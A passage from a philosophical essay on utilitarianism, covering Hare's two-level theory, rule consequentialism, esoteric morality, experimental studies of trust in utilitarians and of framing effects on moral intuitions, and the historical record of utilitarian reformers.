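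The last reason to follow rules is that you would find it hard to trust your neighbors if they would lie, steal or break a promise whenever they had convinced themselves it was for the best. D. H. Hodgson argued in 1967 that promises would be useless among people known to be perfect act utilitarians. Suppose Ben promises to meet Ana. He will go only if going does the most good, which depends on whether she expects him, but she has no reason to expect him unless she thinks going will do the most good. David Lewis replied in 1972 that this circularity can also support trust. If Ana does expect Ben, disappointing her would do harm, so he has a utilitarian reason to go.

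Lewis's reply is good, but it applies to people who calculate perfectly. The case for rules is much stronger for people who make mistakes in their own favor.

### Hare's two levels

Hare built these reasons into a theory of moral thinking, which he set out most fully in *Moral Thinking* (1981). It has three parts:

1. **Everyday rules.** Most of the time we should act on fairly simple principles, such as keeping promises and not stealing. We should hold them firmly enough to feel guilty when we break them.
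2. **Critical thinking.** We choose these principles by asking which ones would do the most good if people like us held them. As *Richard Hare* explains, this level follows universal prescriptivism, Hare's view that a moral judgment prescribes the same thing for every similar case, whoever is on the receiving end. We therefore have to imagine being in each person's place with that person's preferences. Hare thought this led to utilitarianism.
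3. **Switching.** We should think critically about a particular act only when our principles conflict, when none of them fits, or when the case is so unusual that we doubt they were made for it.

Hare used "archangel" for someone who could do all his thinking at the critical level, with complete information and no bias, and "prole" for someone who could only follow rules. He thought that each of us has some of the traits of both.

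Suppose Nora has promised to help Sam move house on Saturday, and a friend offers her a concert ticket. She values the concert at 10 units of welfare and guesses that letting Sam down would do him 6 units of harm, so breaking the promise seems better by 4. But she has forgotten that Sam turned down other offers of help and that he will rely on her less in future. The actual harm is 25 units, so breaking the promise would do 15 units more harm than good.

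Suppose Nora finds a promise inconvenient on 100 occasions. On 90 of them, breaking it would do a net 15 units of harm each time. On nine, it would do 5 units of good each time. On the last, a neighbor needs to get to the hospital, and breaking the promise would do 55 units of good. Nora always notices when she ought to break a promise, but she also talks herself into breaking one in ten of those she ought to keep.

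| Nora's policy | Promises wrongly broken | Result, compared with keeping every promise |
|---|---|---|
| Calculate, without mistakes | 0 | +100 |
| Calculate, with 10% self-serving error | 9 | 100 − 135 = −35 |
| Keep promises except in obvious emergencies | 0 | +55 |

Nora does better following the rule with its one exception unless her error rate is below about 3.3%. This figure leaves out the time she spends calculating and the friends who stop relying on her because they know she calculates. So Hare would tell her to help Sam without reopening the question. If her neighbor collapses on Saturday morning, keeping her promise conflicts with helping in an emergency. She should then think critically, drive to the hospital and call Sam on the way.

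The weak point is deciding when to switch from rules to critical thinking. McDonough (1992), in *Moral Rules, Utilitarianism and Schizophrenic Moral Education*, objects that everyday rules conflict much more often than Hare supposed, and that we often have no ready-made rule, so we would need critical thinking very frequently. Nora's bias can also affect her judgment of what counts as an emergency. If she mistakes just 5% of the ordinary cases for emergencies, she loses 67.5 units, more than she gains from the exception. A two-level utilitarian therefore needs to make switching difficult, for instance by first consulting someone with no stake in the matter.

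### Letting the best rules decide what is right

Hare remained an act utilitarian about what makes acts right, so on his view a person would be right to break a promise whenever that did even slightly more good than keeping it. Rule consequentialists think breaking the promise is wrong if the best rules forbid it.

*Ideal Code, Real World* (Hooker 2000) gives the best-known version of rule consequentialism. It holds that rules are justified if their general internalization has at least as much expected value as that of any alternative. People have internalized rules when they are disposed to follow them and feel guilty when they don't. Hooker imagines 90% of each new generation internalizing the code. He doesn't assume 100% because a code for a world where everyone was decent would not need rules for dealing with people who aren't.

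One objection is that this view collapses into act utilitarianism. Whenever breaking a rule would do more good, we could improve the rule by adding an exception. After enough exceptions, the code would permit and forbid exactly what act utilitarianism does. Hooker replies that we have to count the effort of teaching the code to each generation and the mistakes people would make with it. A rule to keep promises unless breaking them does more good is the policy that left Nora 35 units worse off. The simpler rule is better to teach, so the two theories still permit and forbid different acts.

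J. J. C. Smart had the opposite complaint, that obeying a rule when you know that breaking it would do more good is mere rule worship. Hooker answers that the best code would include a rule requiring people to prevent disasters, even if they have to break other rules to do it. Nora may therefore break her promise in order to get her neighbor to the hospital. His view forbids breaking it for a small gain, which most people already think is wrong.

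That handles the worst cases, but it doesn't explain why a small gain should count for nothing if the point of the rules is to do good. *On the Incoherence Objection to Rule-Consequentialism* quotes Eric Wiland's complaint that it seems "rather arbitrary" to judge rules by the good they do but not acts. Card (2007), in *Inconsistency and the Theoretical Commitments of Hooker's Rule-Consequentialism*, presents the two objections as a dilemma in which the theory is either act consequentialism in disguise or inconsistent.

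Hooker avoids the inconsistency by denying that he starts from a duty to maximize the good. He accepts rule consequentialism because it explains our considered moral beliefs and fits them better than its rivals do. Levy (2008), in *How Not to Argue for Rule-Consequentialism*, rejects arguing for any moral theory this way, but the argument does make Hooker's position consistent. However, he can't offer it to someone who came to utilitarianism through Sidgwick's axioms or Harsanyi's theorem. That person does start from the aim of doing the most good, so the incoherence objection still applies to her.

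### A theory that advises against its own use

An act utilitarian who follows Hare faces a different objection, that a moral theory must be flawed if it implies that people shouldn't use it. Parfit, who discusses this objection in *Reasons and Persons*, called a theory self-effacing if it implies that we should believe some other theory instead. Utilitarianism would be self-effacing if believing it made people so cold or unreliable that they did less good than believers in ordinary morality.

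Parfit denied that utilitarianism would be false if believing it had bad effects by its own standards. He imagined that Satan rules the universe, knows which moral theory is best, and causes belief in that theory to have bad effects by the theory's own standards. This would give us a reason to stop believing the theory, but no evidence against it. Parfit also accepted that we can act wrongly from motives it would be wrong to lose, which he called "blameless wrongdoing". Railton's example of Juan, who visits his wife instead of spending the money on a well, is a case of this.

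Parfit seems right that a theory could be true even if everybody ought to forget it, but such a theory would be no use as a guide to action. Utilitarianism probably isn't such a theory, because somebody has to choose the everyday rules and revise them when circumstances change, and a utilitarian will want those people to know what the rules are for.

A more troubling possibility is that some people know the real justification and others don't. Suppose an examiner could quietly pass a desperate student who had narrowly failed. The student would benefit and no one would be harmed if nobody found out, but marks would lose their value if examiners did this openly. Sidgwick accepted that secrecy can make such an act right, and added that utilitarians should keep this opinion fairly secret too. In a passage reproduced in course notes from Pomona College, he wrote that a utilitarian may reasonably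 want "some of his conclusions" to be "rejected by mankind generally".

Bernard Williams called this "Government House utilitarianism", after the official residences of British colonial governors. He meant an elite that governs by utilitarian reasoning while everyone else believes in simpler rules. Kant, Rawls, Scanlon and Hooker all hold, in different forms, that we must be able to acknowledge a morality openly. By Scanlon's standard, the examiner can't justify herself to the other students if her reason works only while they don't know it. *What's Wrong with Esoteric Morality* (Cholbi 2020) describes an esoteric theory as one that, if true, gives some people sufficient reason not to believe it and rely on it.

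In *Secrecy in consequentialism*, de Lazari-Radek and Singer (2010) defend Sidgwick's view that consequentialism sometimes makes it right to do in secret what it would be wrong to do openly or to recommend. They think this helps explain why we can accept the theory while disapproving of some of its implications. If it is useful for people to condemn examiners who bend the rules, a utilitarian can expect to share that disapproval even in a case where bending the rules was right.

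Their position is milder in practice than it sounds. As Hooker notes in his reply, *Publicity in morality*, they accept strong consequentialist reasons for transparency in most circumstances. The argument about error also counts against secrecy, because nobody can correct a person who acts in secret. The examiner, for example, may well have passed the student because she likes him. The remaining disagreement is about whether an act could *ever* be right because it is secret, and a utilitarian has to say that it could.

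The question also arises in real cases. Voiron and Puumala (2025) consider whether utilitarians could use an esoteric morality for climate change, where no single person's emissions seem to make a difference to the harm. In *Singer's Noble Lie Revisited*, the economist Bryan Caplan accuses Singer of a "noble lie" for asking the public to give much less than his principles imply. That seems unfair, since Singer has published the principles and his reasons for asking for less.

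### Whether people trust utilitarians

Experiments can partly show how much trust a utilitarian loses by being open about her views. Everett, Pizarro and Crockett (2016), in *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments*, ran a series of online experiments with Americans. Participants read what another person had said about a moral dilemma. In most of the experiments, they then played a trust game in which they could send that person money. The experimenters multiplied the amount sent, and the recipient chose how much to return.

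In the footbridge case, Adam can save five workers from a runaway trolley only by pushing a large stranger in front of it. In the trapdoor case, he drops the stranger by flipping a switch. In the switch case, he diverts the trolley onto a track where it will kill one worker. In the last case, a trapped soldier begs his commander not to leave him to be tortured to death, and the commander can spare him only by killing him.

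| Case and number of participants | Sent to someone who rejected the killing | Sent to someone who accepted it | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Footbridge, imaginary money (219) | 63% | 40% | 0.73 |
| Footbridge, real money (144) | 59% | 40% | 0.46 |
| Trapdoor (101) | 67% | 56% | 0.30 |
| Switch (122) | 53% | 59% | 0.17, not significant |
| Trapped soldier (145) | 51% | 64% | 0.33 |

In a larger experiment with 740 people, 70% preferred a partner who rejected the killing in the footbridge case, but 64% preferred one who accepted it in the switch case. So participants distrusted people who would use someone's body to save five others, but not everyone who would kill one person to save five. They also thought better of a person who accepted the footbridge killing if he said the decision had been very difficult.

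Utilitarians are committed both to helping strangers impartially and to sacrificing people when that does the most good. Everett, Faber and colleagues (2018), in *The costs of being consequentialist*, tested the two commitments separately in four studies with 2,086 people. In the first study, 192 participants read about a woman who either helped a relative or did more good for strangers, for example by spending her weekend rebuilding flooded homes instead of cheering up her lonely mother. Participants found her equally moral either way. On a seven-point scale, they rated the woman who helped strangers lower as a friend (5.05 against 6.10) and as a spouse (4.90 against 6.09), but higher as a political leader (5.13 against 4.53).

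*Moral dilemmas and trust in leaders during a global health crisis* (Everett, Colombatto et al., 2021) applied the same distinction to the COVID-19 pandemic. The sample, recruited in late 2020, included 23,929 people in 22 countries after the main exclusions. Three dilemmas were about sacrificing some people's interests for the greater good by giving scarce ventilators to younger patients first, relaxing lockdowns or making contact tracing compulsory. Two were about sending medicine or protective equipment wherever it would do the most good, even abroad. Participants rated their trust in a leader who took one side. They also voted for one of two leaders to control a charitable donation, knowing that the winner could keep some of the money.

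| | Sacrificing some for the greater good | Helping impartially |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the utilitarian leader (1–7) | 3.35 | 4.51 |
| Trust in the non-utilitarian leader (1–7) | 4.95 | 3.98 |
| Votes for the utilitarian leader | 28% | 60% |

The pattern appeared in all 22 countries. The evidence that impartial helping wins votes is weaker than the table suggests, because adjusting for participants' backgrounds and their own views on the policies lowers the 60% to 50%. One of the two statistical models planned in advance for the votes also did not reach its threshold for significance, though the alternatives the researchers tried afterward gave results in the same direction. The leaders were also anonymous and imaginary, whereas voters usually know a lot about real politicians.

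Some later work supports the 2016 finding. FORRT's *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments* records a successful replication by Bostyn and Roets in 2017. *The Effect of Moral Judgment on Bystander Cooperation Behavior* reports that Chinese participants were also less willing to cooperate with people who made utilitarian judgments.

But Bostyn later helped produce the main evidence against a general distrust of utilitarians. Bostyn, Chandrashekar and Roets (2023), in *Deontologists are not always trusted over utilitarians*, analyzed data from 930 people who each played eight trust games. In the dilemma, gas was leaking in a military hospital, and a doctor could save several patients by venting it into a room with one soldier inside. Participants mostly trusted whoever agreed with them, and since most favored venting the gas, they trusted utilitarians more overall. Everett,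 Pizarro and Crockett had rejected agreement as an explanation because participants who accepted the footbridge killing generally didn't favor partners who agreed with them. But Bostyn and colleagues did find this favoritism in their own footbridge data. On this evidence, a utilitarian loses trust mainly when she defends a sacrifice that most people oppose.

Daily Nous' *Deontologists, Utilitarians, and Predictability* (2021) describes research in which people judged utilitarians to be no less moral than deontologists once the descriptions made the utilitarians seem more predictable. This is encouraging for Hare, whose utilitarian keeps her promises out of habit. But these experiments measure utilitarians' reputation rather than their conduct. Bénabou, Falk and Henkel found that people's choices in trolley cases don't predict how they choose in other conflicts between ends and means.

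### Where the advice still differs

Act consequentialists usually recommend familiar rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists not harming innocent people, not stealing, not lying, keeping promises, paying special attention to family and friends, and doing good for others in general. So in ordinary dealings with other people, a two-level utilitarian will behave much like anyone else with good principles. She will also refuse to kill the surgeon's patient, and she won't calculate the consequences first.

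A utilitarian differs most from common morality in how much she does for strangers, which common morality mostly leaves to the individual. A utilitarian choosing rules for affluent people would probably want a definite rule, such as giving away at least a tenth of one's income, and would want people to feel about breaking it as they feel about breaking a promise. She would also give animals' suffering more weight than most people do, since Sidgwick's principle covers every being that can feel pain.

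A utilitarian will also want some people to calculate. A health official deciding how to allocate ventilators has data, time and colleagues who can check her work, and she usually has no personal stake in the answer. Most of the reasons against calculating are therefore weaker for her than for Nora. She should still turn the result into a published rule, so that doctors don't have to weigh one patient against another at the bedside. If the rule puts younger patients first, the pandemic study suggests she will lose some of the public's trust, and a utilitarian has to count that loss too.

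Even when utilitarianism and common morality give the same advice, the utilitarian advice depends on facts that common morality treats as irrelevant. Suppose Nora's judgment improved until she wrongly broke only 1% of her ordinary promises, and nobody trusted her any less for calculating. A utilitarian would then tell her to go back to deciding case by case. Most people would say she still owes Sam what she owed him before.

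## Whether judgments about cases can refute a moral theory

The claim that Nora still owes Sam what she owed him before is a case judgment, a judgment about a particular case that people make without deriving it from a theory. Most objections to utilitarianism rest on judgments like this. The critic argues that utilitarianism implies something about a case, that the implication is wrong, and that utilitarianism is therefore false. Act utilitarianism is a claim about every possible act, so a single true counterexample would refute it.

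A utilitarian can reverse the argument. If utilitarianism is true and implies that the surgeon may secretly kill her patient, then the judgment that she mustn't is mistaken. Both arguments are valid, so we can't decide by logic alone which premise to give up.

### Fitting principles and judgments together

Rawls's answer was "reflective equilibrium", the method of adjusting principles and case judgments to each other until they fit. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* explains, we start with considered judgments, the ones we make when we know the facts, are calm and have nothing to gain, and then look for principles that account for them. When a principle and a judgment conflict, we revise whichever seems less secure on reflection. In the "narrow" version of the method, we keep nearly all our first judgments. Rawls preferred the "wide" version, in which we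 also consider rival principles, the arguments for them and relevant sciences such as psychology, and may have to give up any of our judgments.

Much of the debate about utilitarianism already works like this. Someone who believes both that everyone's welfare counts equally and that Joe may keep his kidney might add a prerogative to her theory. She then learns from Kagan's objection that the prerogative would let Joe kill a stranger for money, so she has to revise the theory again.

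Singer has opposed this method since the 1970s. He pointed out that our judgments about cases may come from abandoned religions, old attitudes to sex, or customs that once helped a group survive, and he saw no reason to make a moral theory fit them. He preferred to look for self-evident principles, as Sidgwick had. Another utilitarian, Richard Brandt, objected that nobody had shown why holding a belief firmly makes it credible, so making such beliefs consistent might produce only a consistent fiction.

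Defenders of the method reply that the wide version can accommodate these criticisms. If Singer convinces us that a judgment is a relic of an old taboo, we can drop it. Singer thinks that a method able to absorb every criticism is "close to vacuous". T. M. Scanlon answers that the method still rules out declaring a whole class of judgments justified, or worthless, before the inquiry begins. That seems right. A utilitarian who uses the method can still reject case judgments, but he needs evidence against them.

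### Trolleys and brain scans

The best-known evidence comes from a 2001 study in which the psychologist and philosopher Joshua Greene and his colleagues scanned people's brains while they considered moral dilemmas. Areas associated with emotion were more active during "personal" dilemmas, such as whether to push the man in the footbridge case, than during "impersonal" ones, such as the switch case.

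Greene explained this with a dual-process theory, in which a fast emotional response makes us object to pushing the man, while slower, more effortful reasoning leads us to conclude that five deaths are worse than one. In a 2008 experiment, his group gave people a distracting task while they thought about dilemmas. The distraction slowed those who accepted the sacrifice but not those who rejected it, as one would expect if only accepting it takes effort. But it didn't make people less likely to accept the sacrifice.

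Singer added an evolutionary explanation in 2005. For most of human history, people could kill each other only at close range, so natural selection could have given us a strong aversion to that kind of violence but not to killing by throwing a railway switch, which became possible only very recently. He and de Lazari-Radek later gave a similar explanation of partiality. Parents who cared more for their own children than for strangers' children left more descendants, so we would probably think such favoritism justified even if it weren't. They thought no comparable explanation covers Sidgwick's principle that a stranger's good matters as much as one's own, since acting on it would hardly have helped anyone reproduce.

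Philosophers call this a debunking argument because it tries to explain a belief in a way that removes our reason to trust it. Applied to the footbridge, it goes roughly like this:

1. People judge that pushing the man is wrong mainly because of an automatic emotional response.
2. The response depends on whether the harm is close and physical, and people would have it whether or not pushing was really wrong.
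3. Whether a harm is close and physical doesn't matter morally.
4. A judgment that depends on something morally irrelevant is no evidence about what is right.
5. So the judgment about pushing is no evidence against utilitarianism.
6. The judgment that we should save the five comes from reasoning about something that does matter, so we can still rely on it.

A calculation shows why the second premise is important. Suppose Ana thinks utilitarianism has a 50% chance of being true, and she would be 30% likely to judge pushing wrong if it were true and 90% likely if it were false. If she does judge pushing wrong, her confidence in utilitarianism should fall to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.9) = 25%. But if evolution made her 90% likely to have that judgment in either case, her confidence should stay at 50%.

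### The moral premise

Selim Berker argued in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience* (2009) that the brain scans add nothing to this kind of argument. The third premise is a moral claim, which no scan could establish. Once we accept it, we only need to know that people's judgments vary with physical closeness, and we can learn that by comparing cases, without knowing which parts of the brain are active.

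Berker also doubted that closeness explains the pattern. In one of Kamm's cases, five people are sitting on a turntable in the path of a trolley. You can push the turntable to swing them to safety, but it will crush a bystander. Kamm thinks you may push it, even though this harm is also close and physical.

Greene later accepted that science needs moral assumptions to support moral conclusions, but he thought fairly uncontroversial ones could be enough. That is sometimes true. If a study found that juries convicted more Black defendants than white ones on the same evidence, nobody would need a disputed moral theory to distrust the verdicts.

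An experiment in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* shows how much it would help Greene to assume that physical contact doesn't matter in itself, which hardly anyone disputes. Participants rated actions from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). Pushing someone in front of a runaway boxcar scored 5.3 on average, dropping him in front of it through a trapdoor scored 4.5, and diverting the boxcar toward him with a switch scored 3.7. So physical contact accounts for about half of the difference between pushing and switching, and we can discount that half.

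The other half remains when the killer only pulls a lever. Deontologists explain it by saying that dropping the man uses him as a means to save the others, while diverting the boxcar doesn't. A utilitarian who wants to debunk this half too must assume that using someone as a means is morally irrelevant, which deontologists deny.

### Whether welfare survives

Evolution also explains why we think pain is bad. Animals that didn't mind injury would have died young, so natural selection would have made us hate pain whether or not it was actually bad. If an evolutionary explanation is enough to discredit a belief, it also discredits the utilitarian's belief that suffering matters. Utilitarians could keep Sidgwick's principle of impartiality, but it would be no use without some idea of what is good for people.

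A utilitarian can reply that we have another reason to believe pain is bad, because anyone in severe pain can tell what is bad about it just by feeling it, and that nothing similar supports the judgment against pushing. The point about pain is plausible, but a critic can make the same kind of reply about other judgments. She may say that when she thinks about a sheriff framing an innocent man, she can see what is wrong with it, namely that the man did nothing to deserve it. The evolutionary argument therefore works best on people who already suspect that a judgment has no good reason behind it, and gives others little reason to change their minds.

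### Willingness to sacrifice and concern for everyone

The last premise of the debunking argument assumes that people who would push the man have reasoned as utilitarians do. Guy Kahane, Jim Everett and their colleagues tested this in 2015. If accepting the sacrifice reflects equal concern for everyone, people who accept it should also be more willing to help distant strangers. Across four studies, they weren't. In one study, people who accepted more sacrifices identified less with humanity as a whole, gave less to charity and were more sympathetic to egoism. In two others, the researchers found no connection between accepting sacrifices and agreeing with utilitarians about helping people in distant countries or giving up one's own interests.

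In 2018 the group proposed that what psychologists had called utilitarian judgment consists of two separate traits. "Instrumental harm" is the willingness to harm some people for the greater good, and "impartial beneficence" is concern for everyone's welfare, however distant they are. Their questionnaire measures each trait with separate statements. The two scores were only weakly related among ordinary people, and people with more empathy scored higher on impartial beneficence but lower on instrumental harm.

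Other research supports the distinction. Knobe reviews evidence in *Philosophical Intuitions Are Surprisingly Stable Across both Demographic Groups and Situations* that people high in psychopathy are more likely to choose the sacrifice. When researchers measured attraction to consequentialism and to deontology separately, empathic concern correlated with attraction to deontology but not with attraction to consequentialism. So someone may accept the sacrifice because she cares a lot about the five, or because she doesn't much mind harming the one. But Knobe also cites evidence that more reflective people give more consequentialist answers, which fits Greene's theory. Both explanations are probably true of some people.

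These findings undermine the claim that accepting the sacrifice is generally a sign of better moral reasoning. They don't show that the answer is wrong, since a callous person can be right by accident. They also make a person who would give most of her income to strangers but never push anyone off a bridge look less odd than utilitarians sometimes suggest. She has a recognizable moral outlook and needn't be a utilitarian who lacks the courage to act on her theory.

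### Order and wording

Case judgments are also poor evidence if they depend on how the cases are presented. To test whether philosophical training protects against this, Schwitzgebel and Cushman recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each participant judged the switch case and either the pushing or the trapdoor case, in random order. Each also chose between two programs for dealing with a disaster. In one version, a disease will kill 800 people unless the government acts. Program A saves 200 of them for certain, and program B has a one-in-four chance of saving everyone. Some participants read how many people would "be saved", and others how many would "die".

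| Judgment and participants | First version | Second version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing and switching equally bad (everyone) | 24% when switching came first | 45% when pushing came first | 21 points |
| Dropping and switching equally bad (everyone) | 46% when switching came first | 70% when dropping came first | 24 points |
| Both actions equally bad (ethics specialists) | 26% when switching came first | 56% when it came second | 30 points |
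| Prefer the risky program (philosophers) | 32% with "saved" | 79% with "die" | 47 points |
| Prefer the risky program (others) | 43% with "saved" | 83% with "die" | 40 points |

The philosophers were no less affected than the others, and neither were those who already knew the cases, had stable opinions about them or called themselves experts. Half of the participants had to wait 15 seconds before answering and were told to consider other ways of describing the case, but this didn't reduce the effects either. Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann later tested ethicists for five biases, in a study described in Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*. The ethicists showed some of the biases, though they did slightly better than laypeople in some cases.

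These results are embarrassing for philosophers, but they don't clearly favor utilitarians. The judgment about pushing hardly moved, scoring 5.5 when it came first and 5.2 when it came second. The judgment about switching moved from 3.2 to 4.2, from the good side of the scale to the bad side, when participants had just considered pushing or dropping someone. So the judgment that agrees with utilitarianism was less stable. The two disease programs also save the same number of people in expectation, since a quarter of 800 is 200. The wording therefore changed people's choice between options that a utilitarian regards as equally good, and it might matter less where one option is clearly worse.

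Which cases people read, and in what order, may also affect the principles they endorse. According to the doctrine of double effect, killing someone as a means to a good end is worse than killing him as a side effect. In an earlier study, *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) found that 62% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine after seeing cases in one order and 46% after seeing them in the other. The later study didn't reproduce this difference, but philosophers in it gave different answers about whether harming someone face to face is worse, depending on whether they had read about pushing or the trapdoor.

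### How often wording changes a judgment

Most people's judgments can stay the same even when the difference between groups is large. Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, reviewed earlier experiments and estimated that about 80% of the judgments they tested would have been the same under either presentation. She concluded that the judgments were much more reliable than critics had supposed.

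However, comparing groups can hide some changes. If 30% of people switch from "wrong" to "permissible" and 10% switch the other way, the groups differ by only 20 points even though 40% changed their answer. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong therefore gave the same people both versions in *Moral framing effects within subjects*. They concluded that the results strengthened the evidence that some moral judgments are unreliable.

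The largest survey of this research, a meta-analysis by McDonald et al. (2021), pooled the results of 146 experiments with 49,564 participants. The experiments tested whether describing the same options in positive or negative terms changes people's judgments. The average effect was moderate (d = 0.50), but correcting for journals' tendency to publish striking results reduced it to 0.22, which is enough to change a minority of judgments.

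McDonald, Yin and colleagues (2019), in *Do framing effects debunk moral beliefs?*, argued that framing would be a problem even if it affected as few judgments as its critics say. If one judgment in five depends on the wording, I need some reason to think mine isn't among them. Often I can get one by retelling the case in different words to see whether my verdict changes. Even if it doesn't, Andow points out in *Reliable but not home free?* that framing can change the strength of an intuition without changing the verdict. This matters for reflective equilibrium, because we have to decide whether a case judgment is strong enough to make us give up an attractive principle.

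Knobe thinks the general view that intuitions shift is mistaken. He distinguishes instability, where people answer the same question differently because of their culture or surroundings, from inconsistency, where a person's answers to different questions can't all be true. He thinks framing effects show inconsistency. When researchers ask everyone the same question, they find surprisingly little variation. One team looked at 14 cases in which earlier writers had suggested that men and women disagree, and found a difference in only one. Pölzler and Paulo (2021), in *Thought experiments and experimental ethics*, list some contrary results, including differences between American, Russian and Chinese answers to trolley cases.

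Stable judgments can still be false. In a study of many countries that Knobe reanalyzed, 47% of people thought free will was possible in a world where earlier events determine everything, and 53% thought it wasn't. The split was similar in every region, yet about half of these people must be wrong. Stability is therefore a good reply to the objection that case judgments depend on accidents like the reader's mood, but not to Greene and Singer, who would expect an evolved bias to appear everywhere.

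### Giving up the principle or the judgment

Schoenegger and Grodeck (2022), in *Concrete Over Abstract*, studied how people handle the conflicts that reflective equilibrium is supposed to resolve. In an online experiment, 543 participants judged particular cases and said which general principles of population ethics they accepted. When a principle conflicted with a judgment, they could withdraw the principle, change the judgment or leave the conflict in place. They were significantly more likely to give up the principle than the judgment. Participants who saw the cases first were also less likely to endorse utilitarian principles initially, but the order had no detectable effect on how many accepted the Pareto principle or a person-affecting one.

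Horne, Powell and Hummel (2015) gave people a dilemma in which most rejected the option with the best outcome. Afterward, they were less confident in a utilitarian principle they had strongly endorsed, and the effect lasted several hours.

This tells us how people reason, and a utilitarian will say that they reason badly. Someone who ticked a box next to a principle five minutes ago may have had no strong reason to accept it, so she can easily give it up. A philosopher who reached the same principle through Harsanyi's theorem would also have to give up one of the theorem's premises. Judgments about cases are also unreliable in population ethics. Participants in the experiments by Caviola and colleagues even approved of adding miserable people to a population whose members were slightly more miserable.

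### Intuitions behind the principles

Utilitarians can't avoid intuitions by starting from principles. Sidgwick accepted his axioms because they seemed self-evident, and Harsanyi's premises persuade people only if they seem right. Rawls counted such beliefs as considered judgments too, because we make judgments at every level of generality. A utilitarian can point to reformers whose principles led them to reject prejudices their contemporaries found obvious, but needs some judgments about cases to know that the reformers were right.

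Many readers accept Singer's principle about preventing harm because it explains why they must save the child in his pond case, though Pölzler and Paulo think the case is meant to illustrate his utilitarianism rather than to give a reason for donating money. If judgments about cases deserve little weight, these readers should give their judgment about the pond no more weight than their judgment about the footbridge.

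General principles can mislead us too. People readily agree that ducks lay eggs, although male ducks don't, and they sometimes even agree that all ducks do. Lerner and Leslie (2013), in *Generics, Generalism, and Reflective Equilibrium*, use research on such sentences to question how much we should trust moral principles when they conflict with judgments about cases. "We should do what makes lives go best" may seem obviously true because it holds in the examples that come to mind, and we may not ask whether it always holds until we consider a case like the surgeon's.

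People who are asked to think impartially also don't reliably favor the highest total. *The Experimental Turn in Moral and Political Philosophy* (Gaitán, Aguiar and Viciana, 2024) describes experiments from the 1980s on the rules people would choose behind a veil of ignorance. Participants overwhelmingly preferred maximizing average income with a guaranteed minimum for everyone, over both Rawls's rule of putting the worst-off first and maximizing the average alone. Since the choice was about income, a utilitarian could accept the minimum as a way of raising total welfare, so the result is weak evidence against utilitarianism, though it doesn't support it either.

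### Which case judgments to trust

Judgments about cases deserve the least trust when they involve enormous numbers. In 1993 the economist William Desvousges and his colleagues asked people what they would pay to save birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answers were $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. People who would pay about the same to save a hundred times as many birds can't be relied on to compare 10 billion lives with 1,000 billion, or to say whether any number of football fans could outweigh Jones's pain. A critic of adding up welfare should therefore use numbers we can picture.

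Our judgments may also be unreliable when a case includes bizarre stipulations. Greene compares our emotional responses to a camera's automatic settings, which work well in ordinary conditions and badly in unusual ones. We know from experience that people who plan secret murders overlook things and that a body may not stop a trolley. A philosopher can tell us to assume that nothing will go wrong, but we can't be sure that we react as if that were true. The secret version of the surgeon case is therefore weaker evidence than critics usually suppose, though not worthless.

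Greene's comparison also gives us a reason to trust judgments about familiar situations. Most people have made promises, favored a friend or seen someone take the blame for another person's act, and they have seen what followed. If a judgment about such a situation stays the same when the case is retold and doesn't depend on physical contact or huge numbers, these experiments give us little reason to discard it.

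The sheriff case meets these standards better than the footbridge or surgeon cases. Real officials have punished innocent people to calm a crowd. Only a few lives are at stake, the sheriff needn't touch anybody, and Knobe lists it among the cases where later research found no difference between men and women. The only unrealistic assumption is that the sheriff can know the plan will work. So someone who is more certain that he mustn't frame the man than that only outcomes matter has a good reason to reject utilitarianism. A utilitarian who is more certain of his principles can still disagree with her, but he can't claim that his view rests on reason and hers only on intuition.

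## What the disputes show about systematic moral theories

Utilitarianism gives sensible advice about painkillers, ventilators and most promises, but many people are shocked by its answer to the secret surgeon case and by the repugnant conclusion. One could conclude that our reactions to such strange cases are mistaken, or that morality is too complicated for any simple theory. One could also take a middle position, that utilitarianism is a useful approximation or one of several theories we should take seriously.

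### The reformers' record

The argument for trusting the theory starts from past moral mistakes. *Future proof ethics*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, predicts that our descendants will find some of our practices as baffling as we find those of the past. It proposes looking for an approach to ethics that will hold up better in hindsight than the intuitions we absorb from our peers. Utilitarians often say that their theory is such an approach, because Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick were ahead of their time.

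The best evidence for this is Bentham's essay *Offences Against One's Self*, written in about 1785 but first published in 1978. When he wrote it, English law punished sex between men with hanging. The essay calls such acts "abominations", so Bentham clearly shared some of his contemporaries' disgust. But he had spent years looking for a good reason to punish them so severely, and "upon the principle utility" he could find none. He argued that the act gives pleasure and causes no pain, because both partners are willing. He added that nobody else has anything to fear from it, and that if the act is harmless, so is encouraging others to copy it by example.

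Bentham then checked the factual claims of other writers. Montesquieu thought the practice weakened men, but Bentham answered that it had been common among Greek and Roman soldiers, whom everyone considered braver than modern ones. Voltaire worried that it would reduce the population, and Bentham replied that celibacy would do so much more surely. He wrote that if this were a reason to burn men alive, "monks ought to be roasted alive by a slow fire".

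Mill's record on women is also impressive. In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), he wrote that sex is as irrelevant to political rights as height or hair color. He argued for women's suffrage in the House of Commons in May 1867 (*John Stuart Mill on votes for women*), but his proposal failed. Sidgwick helped to found Newnham College, Cambridge, for women. Bentham argued in 1789 that what matters is whether animals can suffer, rather than whether they can reason or talk.

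Scarre's *Utilitarianism and Evil* describes how utilitarians also campaigned against slavery. When Thomas Carlyle argued in 1849 for reviving the British slave trade, Mill replied that he knew of nothing "more detestable" that people had ever done to each other. Mill later chaired a committee that tried to prosecute Governor Eyre of Jamaica for murder, after Eyre's reprisals for a riot had killed almost 500 Black people.

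But Mill also worked for the East India Company for 35 years, without ever visiting India, and defended colonial rule. He wrote in *On Liberty* that despotism was a legitimate way to govern "barbarians" if it aimed to improve them and succeeded. Scarre objects that Mill undervalued self-determination and overlooked how power corrupts those who hold it.

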